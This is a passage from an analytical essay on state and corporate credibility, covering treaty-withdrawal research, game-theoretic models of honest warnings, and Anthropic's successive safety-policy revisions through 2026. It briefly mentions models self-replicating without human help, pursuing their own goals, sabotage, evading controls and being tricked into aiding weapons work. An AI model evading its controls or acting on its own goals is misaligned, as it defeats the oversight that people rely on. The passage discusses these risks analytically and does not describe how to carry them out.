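Military alliances offer some evidence about promises of this kind. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, summarising other scholars' work for War on the Rocks, report that countries which keep their alliance commitments attract more interest as partners, and get better terms, than countries which break them. Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) is part of this research. Crescenzi, Kathman, Kleinberg and Wood (2012) add that a state judges a possible partner's reliability partly by how that partner has treated other states in a similar position. For example, a small country deciding whether to trust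 a great power would look at how that power had treated its other small allies.

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) studied withdrawal itself, using the multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations. Between 1945 and 2010, states ratified 2,579 such treaties a total of 74,255 times but withdrew unilaterally only 572 times. Because one withdrawal tends to encourage others, he focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave. For each, he compared how often the remaining members ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left. He made the same comparison for states that had never belonged to the treaty and subtracted one change from the other. Anything that made all states less willing to deal with the departing state would affect both groups and cancel out.

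The remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state over the following seven years. The reduction was greater when the exit attracted more public attention. States outside the treaty showed no significant change.

The last of these findings is surprising because the UN publishes withdrawals, so outsiders had the same information as members. If leaving a treaty revealed that a state was unreliable, outsiders should have become warier too. Schmidt concludes that the wariness comes from direct experience of a partner breaking its commitment. The remaining members have to defend the treaty in public and cope with the diplomatic fallout and any other harm the exit causes. When the US left the Paris climate agreement, the chair of the Least Developed Countries group called it a "betrayal". When it left the nuclear agreement with Iran, the remaining parties expressed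 disappointment and reaffirmed the deal. Australia, which had never been a party, regretted the decision but noted that President Trump had long promised it.

In most of these cases the departing state was within its rights, because most treaties allow members to leave. A state that gives formal notice instead of quietly cheating may even show some respect for the rules, but its partners still get angry. France's allies knew before 1966 that it intended to leave NATO's agreement on the status of forces, and they still tried to punish it when it did. Those who relied on a commitment may therefore not forgive a state for ending it, even if the state used an escape clause or gave plenty of notice.

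A state may leave a treaty because its interests have moved away from those of the other members, in which case it would have signed fewer agreements with them anyway. A brief from United Nations University (2026) gives this some support, reporting that countries which leave international organisations have often drifted away from the other members' preferences and lost power relative to them. Comparing members with outsiders does not remove the problem, because the drift may be away from the members in particular. Schmidt replies that the decline in ratifications comes from the other members holding back, not from changes in the departing state's own behaviour. Those members might be acting out of resentment, distrust or a better understanding of what the departing state now wants, and the count of ratifications can't separate these explanations.

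The members still ratified about 92 of every hundred agreements they would otherwise have ratified with the departing state. That is a real loss, but far from the collapse of trust that angry statements on the day it left might suggest.

The human rights scholar Kathryn Sikkink draws on Schmidt's research to criticise recent American withdrawals from treaties and organisations, arguing that they show the world that the US is an unreliable partner. According to the United Nations University brief, reputational damage is one of the harms of leaving, and it can affect how markets as well as governments see a country. Schmidt's own figures support a narrower claim than Sikkink's, because they show damage among the states that shared the abandoned treaty but none that he could detect elsewhere.

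Schmidt (2024) argues in *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* that a state's withdrawal from a treaty pushes the remaining members to reform it so that cooperation can continue, although the damaged relations delay negotiations on other subjects. A broken commitment can therefore lead the other parties to take more care over their own.

### When the record counts

George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that a state has several reputations, which vary with the context and the issue, rather than a single one. This makes sense because a state's reasons for breaking one promise may not apply to another. If a government breaks a fisheries treaty under electoral pressure from its fishing ports, other governments would be wise to expect less of its next promise about fish, but they have learned much less about whether it will repay its foreign debt.

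The evidence on disputes fits this quite well. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had backed down over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge as one that had not done so in ten years. Some of that difference may come from old disputes resuming, as when a neighbour that gained half a province comes back for the rest. Backing down over other issues had a far smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect fell just short of statistical significance.

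With treaties, the damage is less neatly confined to one field. In Schmidt's data, states that left security or economic agreements lost cooperation on other issues as well, whereas the damage from leaving human rights or environmental agreements stayed within the same field. He attributes the difference to how the harm is distributed. A country that leaves a trade agreement directly harms its trading partners, while one that leaves an environmental agreement spreads the harm thinly over everyone. Dropping an AI safety commitment could resemble either. The added risk to the public is diffuse, as with pollution, but a rival laboratory that kept a matching commitment loses immediately, because the company that dropped its own may now move faster. On this reasoning, the rival should hold the decision against the company on a wider range of issues than the public does, though both should discount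 the company's next safety commitment more than its statements on unrelated subjects.

A country keeps part of its reputation when its leader changes. In the experiment with countries A and B, when the present leader had complete control of foreign policy, a firm record raised estimates of A's resolve by 51 points if that leader had made it and by 28 points if a predecessor had. Renshon and colleagues infer that reputations attach both to countries and to their leaders, and that the leader's own reputation should matter more when the leader has more power. When they described the leader as having very little control, the extra effect of keeping the same leader fell from 23 points to 16, a drop barely larger than the margin of error. In the Iran scenario, the extra effect was 5 points for a weak leader and 11 for a powerful one.

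American officials faced this puzzle in 1956, when the Soviet leadership began to denounce Stalin. They wondered whether Moscow hoped "to gain respectability abroad by virtue of a complete break with the past", and how much the party would keep behaving as before, whoever led it. The experiments imply that a predecessor's conduct should count least against a new ruler in a dictatorship. In a democracy, it should count less against a new president on national security, where presidents have a fairly free hand, than on monetary policy, where they don't.

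In the historical record, by contrast, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that countries whose leader had backed down and then left office faced about the same additional risk as countries whose leader had backed down and stayed. Their average covers every kind of government, including many in which the leader may not have mattered much, so it can hide a difference between dictatorships and democracies. Both studies are still evidence against the idea that an institution can escape its past conduct by replacing its leader.

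How long past conduct continues to matter is less certain than the statistics suggest. In their main analysis, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assumed that the effect of a backdown fades to nothing over ten years. That was reasonable, since a country's interests and circumstances change. They also tried other rates of fading, but they chose these rates rather than estimating them from the data. Schmidt's effect covers seven years. When Argentina's foreign minister judged Britain in 1982, he looked back 26 years to Suez, although Rhodesia gave him a more recent example of the same thing.

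What else an observer knows probably matters more than any of this. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo draw on the political scientist James Fearon's point that leaders attend mostly to new information once a crisis has begun. Each side sees the other's troop movements, receives its messages, and learns things about its interests that it could not have learned from past conduct. Before a crisis, a government deciding whether to make a demand has much less information and must rely more on how its target behaved last time. Press's findings and those of Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo can therefore both be correct. Press searched the records of moments when leaders had unusually good information about their opponents, and found that they ignored the past. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted decisions that leaders made with worse information, and found that past conduct influenced them.

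## Reputation for honesty and the cost of false statements

A government that lets a rival take a disputed reef looks weak, but other governments have no new reason to doubt its ambassadors unless it had sworn to fight for the reef. In that case it also looks untruthful. Researchers who study backdowns mostly don't distinguish countries that had sworn to fight from those that had not, because they set out to measure willingness to fight. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, for example, did not separate the two groups. Anyone judging a warning has to separate them, because a warning's credibility depends on the speaker's honesty, not its resolve.

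### Why governments mostly tell the truth

Diplomats' statements sometimes change what a great power does. In 1876, Russia wanted Germany to stay neutral in a possible war against Austria-Hungary. Bismarck, the German chancellor, replied that Germany would not let Russia deal Austria a death blow. A Russian diplomat cited in Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* wrote that Russia gave up the idea of war for that reason. This influence is surprising because governments have a reason to bluff. A government that cares little about a reef would still like its rival to think it would fight for it, and can easily say so. If every government did this, rivals would stop listening.

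Anne Sartori explains such cases in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) with a model in which similar states have repeated disputes, each over a different issue. Only the state itself knows how much it cares about the issue. It tells its opponent whether it will fight, which takes no resources, and the opponent decides whether to press on. If the state has threatened to fight and the opponent presses on, everyone can see from the state's response whether it was bluffing. If it was, other states stop believing it for a time, so it loses disputes that it could otherwise have settled by saying it would fight.

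A simplified version of the choice shows why this keeps most statements honest. Take a state that does not care enough about an issue to fight for it. If it admits this, it gets nothing. If it bluffs and the opponent gives in, it gains a prize worth v. If the opponent presses on, which happens with probability q, the bluffer still has to give way, and it also loses L, the value of being believed in the next few disputes. Bluffing pays only if

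(1 − q)v > qL

Suppose q is 40 percent and L is 10. Bluffing over a reef worth 3 brings an expected gain of 1.8 and an expected loss of 4, so the state concedes the reef openly and saves its credibility for disputes in which it would fight. For a harbour worth 8, the expected gain rises to 4.8, which exceeds the expected loss. The state will therefore still bluff over prizes this valuable if they are not worth fighting for.

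The states in this model are alike, so a bluff doesn't reveal that a state is inherently dishonest. Other states stop believing a state that bluffs, but later believe it again. States benefit from a reputation for honesty even though the stakes change with each dispute. In a later working paper, *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (2016), Sartori shows that a reputation for resolve, by contrast, won't affect later challengers if a state's willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes. An actor whose interests have shifted can say so without damaging its reputation for honesty.

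In *Deterrence by Diplomacy*, Sartori (2005) applied the theory to the historical record. The theory should explain episodes like China's diplomacy in 1950. The new communist government had announced that it would take Taiwan, but it did not invade after President Truman sent a fleet into the Taiwan Strait. In early October, the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Washington treated the message as a bluff, the troops crossed, and Chinese armies were fighting them within weeks.

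The empty threat over Taiwan may well have made the true one over Korea harder to believe. But American officials also distrusted the ambassador who delivered the message, and they thought China was too worn out by civil war to fight the United States, which is how Press would expect them to reason. The statistics on disputes are similarly ambiguous, because a country that yields after threatening war damages both reputations, and the count cannot show which loss drew the next challenger. The evidence that honesty has a separate effect is weaker than the evidence that records matter in general.

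Trager offers a rival explanation for the same puzzle. A threat can spoil relations as soon as someone makes it. The Tsar had expected a promise of neutrality, and Bismarck's answer visibly upset him for days. A Russia that felt abandoned might look for friends elsewhere, and Germany would not have run that risk for a country it didn't care about. On this account, Bismarck's words were informative because saying them was risky, so others could tell he meant them without waiting to see what he did.

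Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, also consider the citizens who can remove a leader. They too think credibility comes from the future benefits of a reputation for honesty, and they compare a case in which that reputation belongs to the country with one in which it belongs to the leader. In the second case, a president whom rivals have caught bluffing hurts his own citizens, because nobody abroad will believe him. The citizens have reason to remove him, since a successor would start with no record of bluffing. He knows this and bluffs less, so foreigners have more reason to believe a leader who answers to voters than one who does not.

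A company's board could play the part of the citizens if it can dismiss the chief executive and cares whether outsiders believe the company. Founders who control their own boards would benefit less from this mechanism. Dismissing a chief executive who bluffed would probably restore only part of the lost credibility, because respondents in the experiments on countries A and B held a predecessor's conduct against a new leader, though less heavily.

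### An adviser who might be an enemy

In Sartori's model, states know that they are dealing with others like themselves, whereas people who listen to an AI company are less sure what it wants. The economist Joel Sobel studied this kind of uncertainty in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), where one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are unknown and only the other's actions can show that he is reliable. An adviser then has an incentive to be accurate and useful because that makes him credible, and even an enemy has an incentive to do the same until he is ready to exploit the trust he has gained.

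In a two-period example, a museum curator buys paintings on a dealer's advice. She is considering one worth £10,000 this year and will consider one worth £100,000 next year. She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the dealer is honest and a 40 percent chance that he is a crook who pockets whatever she loses. She follows his advice if she thinks it is more likely to be true than false, and she learns soon after each purchase whether it was true.

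A crooked dealer who lies about the first painting makes £10,000, but the curator never listens to him again. If he tells the truth, he makes nothing this year and £100,000 next year by lying about the second painting, so he tells the truth about the first. An honest dealer would have said the same, so the curator should still put the chance that her dealer is honest at 60 percent. She follows his advice on the second painting, and there is a 40 percent chance that it costs her £100,000.

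If the expensive painting comes first, a crook lies at once, because the later prize is only £10,000 and not worth waiting for. So if the dealer's report turns out to be true, she can be certain that he is honest, whereas she learned nothing from a true report when the cheaper painting came first. A good record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a liar would have behaved differently while building it.

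Years of good conduct can prove little about a person's loyalty, as a model in *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) shows. A board fills the same post five times. Each term, a dull candidate is worth half a point, while a brilliant one is worth a full point if he follows the board's policy and nothing if he follows his own. The board thinks there is only a one in three chance that the brilliant candidate shares its views, so for a single term it would hire the dull one. Over five terms, it hires the brilliant one for at least the first four, because even a disloyal candidate wants to be reappointed. A disloyal candidate follows the board's policy for the first three terms, has an even chance of doing so in the fourth, and follows his own policy in the fifth.

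During the first three terms, the board's estimate of him stays at one in three. A loyal fourth term raises it only to one half. The board has still acted sensibly, since it got three terms of excellent work from someone who may have despised its policy. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study a spy that withholds intelligence to seem ignorant, describe the same sequence as typical of such models, in which the agent first builds trust and then exploits it, after which the trust is gone.

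Most of an AI company's statements concern small matters, such as a test score or a minor incident, where it would gain little by lying. Even a dishonest company would usually tell the truth about these. Years of accurate test reports are therefore weak evidence that the company is honest when it calls for governments to slow the whole industry, where it could gain much more by lying. A proven lie in one of those reports, however, would be strong evidence that the company is dishonest.

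### Honest advisers who sound biased

Stephen Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, questioned Sobel's assumption that an honest adviser always tells the truth. His example is a social scientist who is not racist and has concluded that affirmative action is bad policy. A racist would give the same advice, so giving it makes her look racist, and officials may then discount what she says on other subjects. So even if she cares only about good policy, she has a reason to recommend what she thinks is wrong.

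In Morris's model the adviser receives a signal that is right with probability γ (gamma). With probability λ (lambda) she is unbiased and wants what the listener wants. Otherwise she always wants the listener to lean the same way, whatever the facts. Suppose the bias is towards alarm, so that a biased adviser always says there is danger, and suppose the listener starts out thinking danger and safety equally likely. In the last period, when nobody has a reputation left to protect, an unbiased adviser reports her signal truthfully. After a warning the listener should then believe

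P(danger) = (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

With a signal that is right 90 percent of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that the adviser is unbiased | Belief in danger after a warning | Belief in danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83% | 10% |
| 50% | 63% | 10% |
| 20% | 54% | 10% |

If people suspect a speaker of bias towards alarm, distrust makes the speaker's warnings less credible but not their reassurances, because a biased speaker would never have given those. If the suspected bias runs the other way, reassurances lose credibility and warnings keep it. When a company suspected of playing down danger to sell its products gives a warning, people should believe it with 90 percent confidence in this example, however little they trust the company. The direction of the suspicion therefore matters at least as much as its strength. Critics who think AI companies warn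 of danger to advertise how powerful their models are, or to bring in rules that smaller rivals can't afford, will discount a warning that critics worried about corporate complacency should take very seriously.

The earlier period is worse for honest advisers. In Morris's model, biased advisers warn more often, so every warning lowers the speaker's reputation, even when it turns out to be right. Being right only changes the size of the loss. An honest adviser who wants people to listen next year is therefore tempted to keep quiet this year. If she cares enough about next year, the model has no equilibrium in which her advice conveys any information. Concern for reputation keeps Sartori's diplomats honest, but it can also stop a scientist from reporting something true and alarming.

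### Signals and indices

Listeners can also look for evidence that a liar could not easily produce. Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). As Jack Snyder summarises it in *Robert Jervis*, signals are statements of intention that an actor can make "on the cheap", while indices are evidence of how the actor will behave that is too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. A general can announce that he will hold a frontier whether he means to or not, but moving half his army there is harder to do for show. Scholars now usually call these cheap talk and costly signals, though the second term leaves out indices that cost nothing extra, such as a nervous man's trembling hands, which are informative because he can't stop them.

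Two kinds of evidence beyond a company's own statements can help people judge its warning about AI risk. Logs of a model evading its controls help show whether the danger exists, and the money the company spends on containing the model helps show whether its managers believe in the danger. Abandoning a safety pledge can also reveal what managers believe, but how much it reveals depends on how often a sincere company would have done the same.

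Actors can manipulate indices, a problem Jervis also examined. Once outsiders start watching a company's safety spending, for example, the company has a reason to relabel other spending as safety. Observers may also overlook good evidence. Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests influence which indicators people find credible, so a state's political leaders and its intelligence services can rely on different indicators when judging the same adversary. Similarly, a safety researcher might be persuaded by a company's logs, while a legislator might never open them and instead ask why the company hasn't stopped selling the product.

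### Warnings that nobody can check

An opponent can expose a bluff by pressing on, but a warning of a rare catastrophe may never face a comparable test. Suppose a company claims that some AI disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a sceptic puts the chance at 0.1 percent, and an observer thinks the two are equally likely to be right. After five years without a disaster, her confidence in the company's figure should have dropped only from 50 percent to 49. Even with figures of 10 percent and 1 percent, it would drop only to 38. If the disaster does happen, it settles the argument too late to be of much use.

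Precautions make it even harder to judge a warning by what happens afterward. Before 1 January 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits and might fail when the date changed. Very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs worked or the danger had been exaggerated. If precautions completely prevent a disaster, none occurs whether the warning was true or false, so its absence should not change anyone's opinion of the person who gave the warning. Audiences may punish that person anyway, and experiments on false alarms could measure whether they do.

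Sartori's model loses most of its deterrent against lying when lies are unlikely to be discovered. If q, the probability of discovery, is close to zero, the expected gain from a lie, (1 − q)v, exceeds the expected loss, qL, for almost any prize. A speaker who would gain from a false warning about a remote danger therefore risks little by giving one. Replacing leaders, as in Guisinger and Smith's model, doesn't solve this, because a board can't dismiss a chief executive for a lie that nobody has discovered. Honest speakers also can't build up a record of correctly predicting rare disasters. Jarczewski reports Goldman's view that a track record is the only reasonably safe test available to laypeople, but for these warnings there is hardly any record to consult.

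Warnings also differ from bluffs in that the speaker can be honestly mistaken. A government that threatens war knows roughly what it intends, while a company forecasting the behaviour of future AI models is guessing. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended Sobel's theory to insiders and market gurus whose information is imperfect. They found that a dishonest insider can mislead the public repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that he is dishonest, because an honest insider would sometimes be wrong too.

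In the curator's problem, if honest dealers never made mistakes, one false report would reduce her confidence that the dealer is honest from 60 percent to zero. But if even an honest dealer misjudges one painting in five, a crook who misjudges just as many and always reports the opposite of what he sees is wrong about four in five. A false report then reduces her confidence to 27 percent. A crook who lies only occasionally would lose less of her confidence with each false report. Financial markets at least produce new prices every day against which to compare a guru's tips. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* concludes that where honesty is hard to verify, it may be necessary to restrict trading by insiders, which makes lying less profitable even if the liar is never caught.

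Morris's result about the direction of bias still applies, because the listener can use it on hearing the warning, without waiting for an outcome. Trager's idea also applies if a warning brings trouble to the company that gives it. A firm that tells governments its products may be dangerous invites regulation and may frighten its customers, and a firm that privately thought the danger trivial would have less reason to accept those consequences. This argument is weaker the more the firm expects the warning to attract investors or slow its competitors.

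Sobel's argument also holds, but reputation restrains a speaker only while the speaker expects to need to be believed later. A company convinced that AI will transform the world within two years may see little reason to protect its reputation beyond that. Because it believes its own warning, it is tempted to exaggerate to get action. A company that invented its warning expects to be in business long afterwards, so it has more credibility to lose if anyone can show that it lied.

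Someone might be able to show, without waiting for a catastrophe, that a company's warning was insincere, because its test results, internal messages and forecasts record what it knows. If its managers warned the public about a danger they dismissed in private, a leaked message or a departing employee could expose them within months. The chance of exposure, q, then depends on how many people have inside knowledge and are free to talk. If q is substantial, Sartori's penalty applies again, and the company can lose its reputation for honesty even if nobody ever learns whether the danger was real.

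## How AI companies loosened their safety commitments

AI companies publish their safety policies, usually with dates and version numbers, so anyone can compare a company's past commitments with its current ones. Anthropic has the fullest public record. In September 2023 it published the first frontier safety framework, a policy on testing a company's most capable models and the safeguards they require, and it has revised that policy eight times. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted a framework.

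### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

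Anthropic committed, in bold type on the policy's second page, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It would test its models every three months, and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. The tests would trigger early, to leave a margin before models became dangerous. If a test triggered and the required security was not ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until the security was in place. If it had already passed that level, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford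 a pause.

A rival's actions could release Anthropic from these commitments only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic explained in a footnote that it would ignore other companies' models when judging how much danger its own added. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and it did not think a rival's dangerous model would justify one of its own.

Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government's interest in such policies, that it was "unilaterally adopting" its protocols. It called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of those protocols.

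Anthropic also said from the start that the policy would evolve, and that its board could change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. But it expected most changes to be incremental, such as a new safety level or a different set of tests. A careful reader in 2023 would have expected the thresholds to change, but would have had much less reason to expect Anthropic to drop its commitment to pause.

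### Looser terms in 2024 and 2025

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and found four shortfalls. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model could do. Anthropic published these small breaches, judged that they had posed minimal risk, and promised to track its compliance better. It also concluded that the policy needed more flexibility. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin.

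Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause to cover cases where a rival had crossed, or was about to cross, a danger threshold without equivalent protections. In 2023, Anthropic had refused to treat a rival's dangerous model as an excuse for one of its own. It now reasoned that if a rival was already putting the world at serious risk, Anthropic would add only a little risk by relaxing its safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company, if it used the clause, to issue a warning acknowledging how much risk AI systems posed, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

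Anthropic made two smaller changes just before the requirements they relaxed would have applied. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that hold the model weights. It first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model that month.

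The company gave reasons for both changes. It said dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels, so it preferred to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also worried less about theft by an employee than about ordinary users tricking a model into helping with weapons, because far more people could do that. These may be good reasons, but when a company relaxes a requirement just before having to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether its analysis or the deadline prompted the change.

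Anthropic kept its commitment to pause through all of these changes. In version 2.2, it still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready, managers would first try interim measures, such as moving its weights to an isolated network. If those were inadequate, they would withdraw the model or delete the weights, though Anthropic expected to need such steps rarely. Anthropic would also pause the training of any equally capable model until ASL-3 security was ready.

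### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. It had hoped that its tests would show clearly when a model became dangerous, and that the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. But it explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a long laboratory trial. Meanwhile, politicians in Washington had turned to competitiveness and growth. The policy's later levels might also have required security against the most capable state hackers, which RAND, an American research organisation, had judged "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining those levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

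Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic had expected to require itself to protect against theft by well-resourced state hackers, but the new version moves this measure to the industry list. It also moves the duty to make a strong argument that the most capable models are safe. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following this list unilaterally.

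Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were approaching. Under version 2.2, a model able to do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold but said it was increasingly difficult to be confident. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with one that a model would cross only if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic gained little from the change, though the timing looks bad. It already had ASL-3 security, and it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered much of what the written case would have covered. The old threshold would probably not have forced a pause.

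Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons), limits on who can bypass them, and controls against theft of the model weights. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether the company follows its own procedures.

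The main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain in the report whether it thinks the benefits justify the danger. If the company goes ahead partly because rivals' models pose the same danger anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, describe what it has done to alert the public and regulators, and get the approval of its board and the Trust. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

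Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals with dates, and publicly grades its own progress. It says the goals are "not hard commitments".

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse than theirs. A single careless laboratory near the frontier would prevent either promise from applying. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

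| Version | When Anthropic would stop | How rivals could change this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Its models outgrow its safeguards | Only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Its models outgrow its safeguards and interim measures are not enough | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | It has a clear lead, or every relevant rival has strong safeguards that it has not matched | One careless rival near the frontier removes the duty to stop |

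According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could weaken if rivals had none. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is well ahead. The two policies might lead to the same conduct if everyone could see what rivals were doing, but Anthropic admits that it often won't know. Under the new policy, that uncertainty favours continuing development with the weaker safeguards.

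The company has revised the policy four more times. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which makes the reports harder to slant. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, weakened another check on them. Anthropic had promised to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a lightly edited version. It says that some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Many employees could still notice a misleading report, though fewer than before. Version 3.4 was still in force in December 2026, according to Anthropic.

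In April, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 it says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Nobody could hold the company to this statement of intent, but it did delay training a new model in November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Anthropic has met one of its roadmap goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, the company finished building an internal method of breaking its own weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. This is only modest evidence that Anthropic would keep a more demanding promise, because the company judged its own success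 and the goal demanded far less of it than a pause would have. A harder goal is due soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has promised a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite and has given the fullest defence of it. In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea of such policies. He says the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards sooner and to try out practices that governments might later require. He also says a voluntary pause was never a main goal, and he does not think promising one unilaterally was ever a good idea.

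By early 2026 the promise was becoming a practical problem. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross thresholds requiring security against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security in time without pausing, possibly for years, and he expected some rivals to treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thought the old policy distorted the company's judgement, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold might trigger consequences that staff considered disastrous. Karnofsky (2026) adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

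He is right about the power to revise. His claim about other developers fits the policy from October 2024 onwards, but it overstates what Anthropic wrote in 2023, when it mentioned only an extreme emergency and explicitly rejected a rival's dangerous model as an excuse. His description of the pause commitment as "implied" is also only partly accurate. In the bold sentence of 2023, Anthropic did write that following its safety levels "implies that we commit to pause", but two pages later it committed, without that qualification, to pause training before a model's abilities outstripped the security measures in place.

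Anthropic employees apparently described the policy in even firmer terms in person. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says staff told him more than a dozen times that it bound them as Odysseus was bound to the mast, so that they could not give in to temptation later. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Habryka recalls employees saying they were ready to pause if they could not secure their models against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

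Habryka's accounts of private conversations are hard to check, but one exchange took place in public. Soon after the policy appeared, a critic complained that it did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the bold sentence and called such criticism "exceedingly lazy". Hubinger has since said that he meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. His words can be read that way, though few readers would have done so at the time. He also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause, which suggests that he believed in them.

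Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, has conceded more. He thinks the new policy is better, but that the company's early text and its employees' statements made the commitments sound much more rigid than he now thinks sensible. He thinks this showed poor judgement, and includes himself in the criticism. He also says that from January 2025 staff could read early discussions of a similar replacement policy. If so, people inside Anthropic were already discussing how to replace its policy when, in May 2025, the company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A company may discuss a change for a year without deciding on it, and Thomas denies that there was a single moment of decision, but anyone relying on the promise during that year would have wanted to know about the discussions.

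Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have kept the old policy simply because it had promised to. Habryka calls the policy unworkable and says dropping it was right. Mowshowitz credits the company for announcing the change before the commitment fell due. They object that Anthropic benefited from the promise and should now accept the consequences of breaking it. Staff had used it to answer critics, and people who worried about AI had used it to justify working there. Mowshowitz also recalls that employees had earlier led outsiders to believe Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, which it later did. He thinks the company should now say "intending" where it still says "committed". He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at a real sacrifice.

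Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the change was not a U-turn, and that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not have helped anyone. Someone can accept this defence of the decision and still think the company broke its word.

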